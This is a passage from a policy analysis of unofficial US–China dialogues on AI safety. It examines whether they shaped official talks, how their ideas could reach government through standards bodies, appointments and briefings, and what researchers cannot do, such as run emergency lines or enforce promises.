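Coincidence is also likely when so many unofficial groups discuss so many subjects. Suppose that officials choose one subject from a list of 12, and that a dialogue has already covered four of them. The dialogue will match the official agenda one time in three by luck. If 12 dialogues each cover four subjects chosen independently, the chance that at least one of them matches is

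1 − (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.99

Real dialogues do not choose their subjects independently, so the true figure is lower, but some group will nearly always be able to claim credit. The Dubai meeting also covered loss of control, AI systems that behave inconsistently, and nuclear weapons. Other groups lobbied for other subjects. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China two weeks before the summit to argue that loss of control was one of the greatest risks. Bessent did not mention loss of control when he described the agenda, and nobody cites their trip as a case of transfer.

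The essays may have had more effect in Beijing, where the foreign ministry relies on Tsinghua scholars for advice. Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, notes that China's official announcement in May gave no details of what the talks would cover. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminals, which is close to the essays' subject. But a Chinese think tank had cited Mythos in an essay on AI risk during the week of the summit, so alarm over hacking could also explain the statement.

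Almost the only evidence so far that the essays shaped the agenda is when they were published. A Treasury planning paper that cited them would be stronger evidence, as would an official's account of having used them.

### Standards bodies, new jobs and briefings

Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that the Americans who take part in Track 2 talks and those who advise Congress on AI strategy are largely separate groups with different donors. He does not assume that good research will reach policymakers on its own, so he proposes connecting joint research with government through standards bodies, regular briefings, and the recruitment of participants into official posts.

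#### Standards bodies

Li wants Track 2 participants to have designated contacts at NIST in the United States and at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. This would suit the glossaries, since both bodies have to define terms. But the teams copied many of their definitions from official documents, so the contacts would mostly receive definitions that their own governments wrote. On "loss of control", TC260 has influenced the glossary rather than the reverse, because the Chinese entry bases its definition on the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework.

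A comparison of the two countries' definitions would be more useful to a standards body than either list alone. American participants could submit one to NIST without waiting for a formal liaison. For example, NIST is still accepting comments on its draft guidance on measuring uplift, and the Chinese practice of counting terrorist misuse as loss of control is relevant to that guidance. A formal liaison would be harder to arrange because the NIST centre's official tasks include securing American dominance of international standards.

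#### Jobs in government

Haas's theory favours influence through people who move into government. Li's example is Jade Leung, who took ideas and professional contacts from research into Britain's AI Security Institute, which shows that this route can work in a third country. It is unreliable in Washington. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American testing centre, because he had worked at the company. If working for an American developer was disqualifying, years of meetings with Chinese security scholars would be unlikely to help a candidate. Appointees may also leave when the president does, as the officials who ran the Geneva channel did.

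Chinese scholars can advise the state without giving up their university posts, so they depend less on appointments to government office. Xue Lan of Tsinghua has done this for years as chair of a national expert committee.

In the United States, moves into industry may matter more than Li allows, because American developers still decide for themselves which safeguards most of their models need. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. According to Asia Society, the forum shares with other companies a method for detecting dangerous nuclear questions that Anthropic developed with the government's nuclear security agency. An idea from the dialogue could reach developers the same way without first becoming policy, though there is no evidence yet that one has.

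#### Briefings

Briefings are the easiest of Li's routes, and the Track 2 group that met in Thailand already gives them. Li wants Congress to invite participants too, and to treat their dialogues as "intelligence, not concession". This might persuade some sceptics in Washington, but it could endanger the Chinese participants. China has broadened its espionage law since 2023, and a scholar there may not want to attend a meeting that American lawmakers describe as a source of intelligence. Calling the briefings expert advice would be safer and just as accurate. Li also exaggerates when he calls the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue the main way to learn about Chinese thinking on AI governance, because much of that thinking is in published regulations and standards.

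Research could also reach the government through public comments. After the May summit, Washington asked for comments on a planned US–China Board of Trade, and Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, proposes doing the same for AI. He suggests asking, for example, which safety measures would work less well without the other government's involvement. Private briefings leave almost no trace, but anyone could later compare written submissions with what the government proposed to Beijing. That would make it much easier than in the cases above to establish whether researchers' ideas had reached policy.

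### Agencies that could act on the advice

Even well-briefed officials need an agency that can act on the advice, and Asia Society argues that neither government has one. Such an agency would have to test models, assess national security threats, understand the industry, deal with foreign governments and have access to the country's leader. Asia Society warns that if leaders endorse a dialogue without such an agency behind it, the two sides can talk but have no process for carrying anything out.

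Suppose that American and Chinese scientists agreed on a threshold above which a model gives too much help with biological weapons. In the United States, the NIST centre could test models against it but could not require anyone to comply. The State Department's arms control bureau might want to negotiate on it, but the Treasury leads the talks with China. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, but the review concentrates on cyberattacks. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the test. The foreign ministry could discuss the threshold abroad but could not instruct the security services or the industrial ministries.

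An idea that reaches the Cyberspace Administration of China could become a rule much faster than the same idea in Washington. Asia Society presents the two systems as roughly parallel, but its own account of the administration suggests this difference. The administration requires security assessments of large language models and requires companies to register their generative AI services with it. If it adopted the scientists' threshold, Chinese developers would have to comply before releasing a model to the public. No American agency has a comparable general power. However, the administration might never adopt the threshold, because it deals mainly with online content and has no special expertise in biological weapons.

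Some kinds of agreement are also possible without a suitable agency. Biden and Xi needed no testing centre to affirm human control over nuclear weapons, because they were declaring a principle and each could speak for his own government. Common safety guidelines or exchanges of test results would require technical staff with authority to act for years after the presidents had agreed. Unofficial groups that want a quick result therefore have an incentive to recommend declarations, even if these change little.

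Xiao and Asia Society both use the phrase "expertise-authority gap", but for different problems. Xiao is concerned that companies, universities and safety groups know most about the risks of frontier AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. She suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming emergency contacts for AI. Researchers with urgent findings would then know whom to call, although the larger problem of divided responsibilities would remain.

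### What researchers cannot do

Unofficial research cannot commit a state. During the January 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. Participants can agree on a sentence in an afternoon because it does not bind their governments. The comparable sentence in Lima took more than a year because officials had to consider what it would mean for their weapons and their allies. Chan, whose essay might seem to have influenced policy, made the same point about China in October 2026, when he told a Brookings audience that it mattered to have a "green light from the top", as China Daily reported.

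Unofficial research cannot open secret facilities. Since April 2024, the American nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society. Under the June 2026 order, the government will also use a secret benchmark for hacking ability to decide which models it reviews. Scholars without a security clearance cannot compare that benchmark with a Chinese one, or even find out whether the two governments worry about the same level of ability. The Thailand group met the same obstacle when it discussed accidents with AI weapons. Its members accepted that neither country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its armed forces, so they tried to write standards for how each country should investigate its own accidents and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the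 fault. They could not visit a base to check whether anyone followed those standards.

Unofficial research cannot enforce a promise, which even governments find difficult. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that. Lu made a similar point at the webinar, saying that countries accuse each other of breaking the rules of responsible behaviour in cyberspace because compliance is hard to verify. A government can at least respond to a breach with sanctions or by withdrawing from another agreement, while a researcher who discovers one can only publish it or stop attending meetings.

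**Unofficial research cannot run an emergency line.** Somebody has to answer at any hour, confirm who is calling and reach people who can shut down a system or hold back a military response. A university centre has no such staff and no authority over a laboratory or an army. Even an official line can fail. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on the two countries' crisis line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

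Researchers can help officials prepare for a crisis. In one exercise that the Thailand group used, an error in a weapon's algorithm caused one fictional country to shoot down another's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible had already done a great deal to make its safety standards and technology transparent. For the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Schneider wrote similar scenarios in which the accident could have happened to either side, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Officials could use such exercises to decide which records they would need during a real incident, but they would still have to handle the incident themselves.

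### Whether Chinese participants speak for the state

Americans who distrust these dialogues often say that Chinese scholars cannot really speak unofficially. The membership of the China AI Development and Safety Research Network gives this view some support, since none of the six members that Asia Society names resembles a privately funded American think tank. Two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, have direct ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have government backing, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance belongs to a public university. The sixth, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, is led by Andrew Yao, an eminent scientist whom the state also honours.

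These ties differ, however. A ministry can tell the staff of its research institute what to write, while a famous professor has more freedom to disagree. Carnegie researchers studying the network called it a "loose coalition", as Li notes in China Focus, and nothing suggests that it negotiates as one body. Chinese participants also tell foreigners about disagreements at home, as Xiao did when she described the debate in China over artificial general intelligence. They have much less freedom on military questions. For instance, the Chinese glossary entry on autonomous weapons relied on a paper China had submitted to the United Nations.

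Chinese scholars' closeness to the state also lets them pass on what they hear. An independent scholar whom no official would listen to might speak more frankly but could do little to pass on American views. With scholars close to the state, the Americans are less sure that they are hearing a personal opinion, but their own views are more likely to reach the government. The former official in the DefenseScoop article assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted to convey information and an intelligence report would deliver it faster.

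The main danger is that Americans will mistake a Chinese scholar's view for official policy, or the reverse. Schneider noted that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the dialogue's members were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Americans can therefore seldom use a published text to check what a Chinese participant says about the military. A joint paper would be easier to use if each author stated which views came from official documents and which were personal. The Americans should do this too, since several of them used to work for the Pentagon or the White House and some still brief officials there.

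### Agreement among people who already want to agree

People who think talks with the other country are pointless rarely attend them, so those who do attend may find more common ground than exists between their governments. Kimmel tested this in 2026 by asking seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

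Thirteen people, most of whom Kimmel knew personally, are too few to measure the difference reliably. The former officials may also be too pessimistic, because their experience comes from years of failed talks on other subjects. But the result is what one would expect if optimists join dialogues and pessimists stay away. It is a good reason not to treat a consensus statement as a forecast of what governments will sign.

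Participants can reduce the problem by recording where they disagree. An argument in the Thailand group's series revealed more than a joint statement would have. In a discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons, a Chinese official suggested that 75% safety was enough and, when challenged, asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking, but the Americans learned that they could not assume the two sides agreed on acceptable risk. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams sometimes found it just as useful to compare which scenarios each side had chosen to write, because the choices showed what each side feared most.

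Organisers could also invite more sceptics, such as former trade negotiators or the security specialists who advise Congress. The meetings would probably produce fewer joint texts, but officials would learn much more about what might work from an agreement that survived the sceptics' objections.

### Talks as an excuse for doing nothing

A government that does not want to act can point to talks as a sign that it takes the risks seriously. Kimmel writes that officials on either side may want talks without action because they need another item for a summit announcement, want their country to look responsible, or hope to delay binding rules. He is writing about official talks, but unofficial ones could serve the same purpose with even less effort, since no minister has to attend.

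Recent history gives this objection little support, at least for the unofficial dialogues. Washington stopped talking to Beijing about AI risk because of a failed meeting, an election and a change of policy, and it would probably have done so even if Brookings and Tsinghua had never met. Unofficial talks did not stop the two governments from resuming when alarm over Mythos gave them a reason to. Sullivan values Track 2 work and wants it to continue, but he insists that it cannot replace contact between governments. Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao do not present it as a replacement either. In Tsinghua CISS's June 2026 collection, Sun calls it a supplementary channel that can build expert agreement to support official talks.

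The objection has more force now that official talks exist, because a dialogue with no deadlines can continue for years without result. Outside experts can make that harder by saying in advance what would count as progress. At the October 2026 event reported in China Daily, Chan hoped the governments would use the session planned for November to make the talks a regular, structured dialogue and to find some way of communicating about fast-moving AI incidents across borders. He considered both feasible. By 5 December the governments had announced neither a November session nor a working incident channel.
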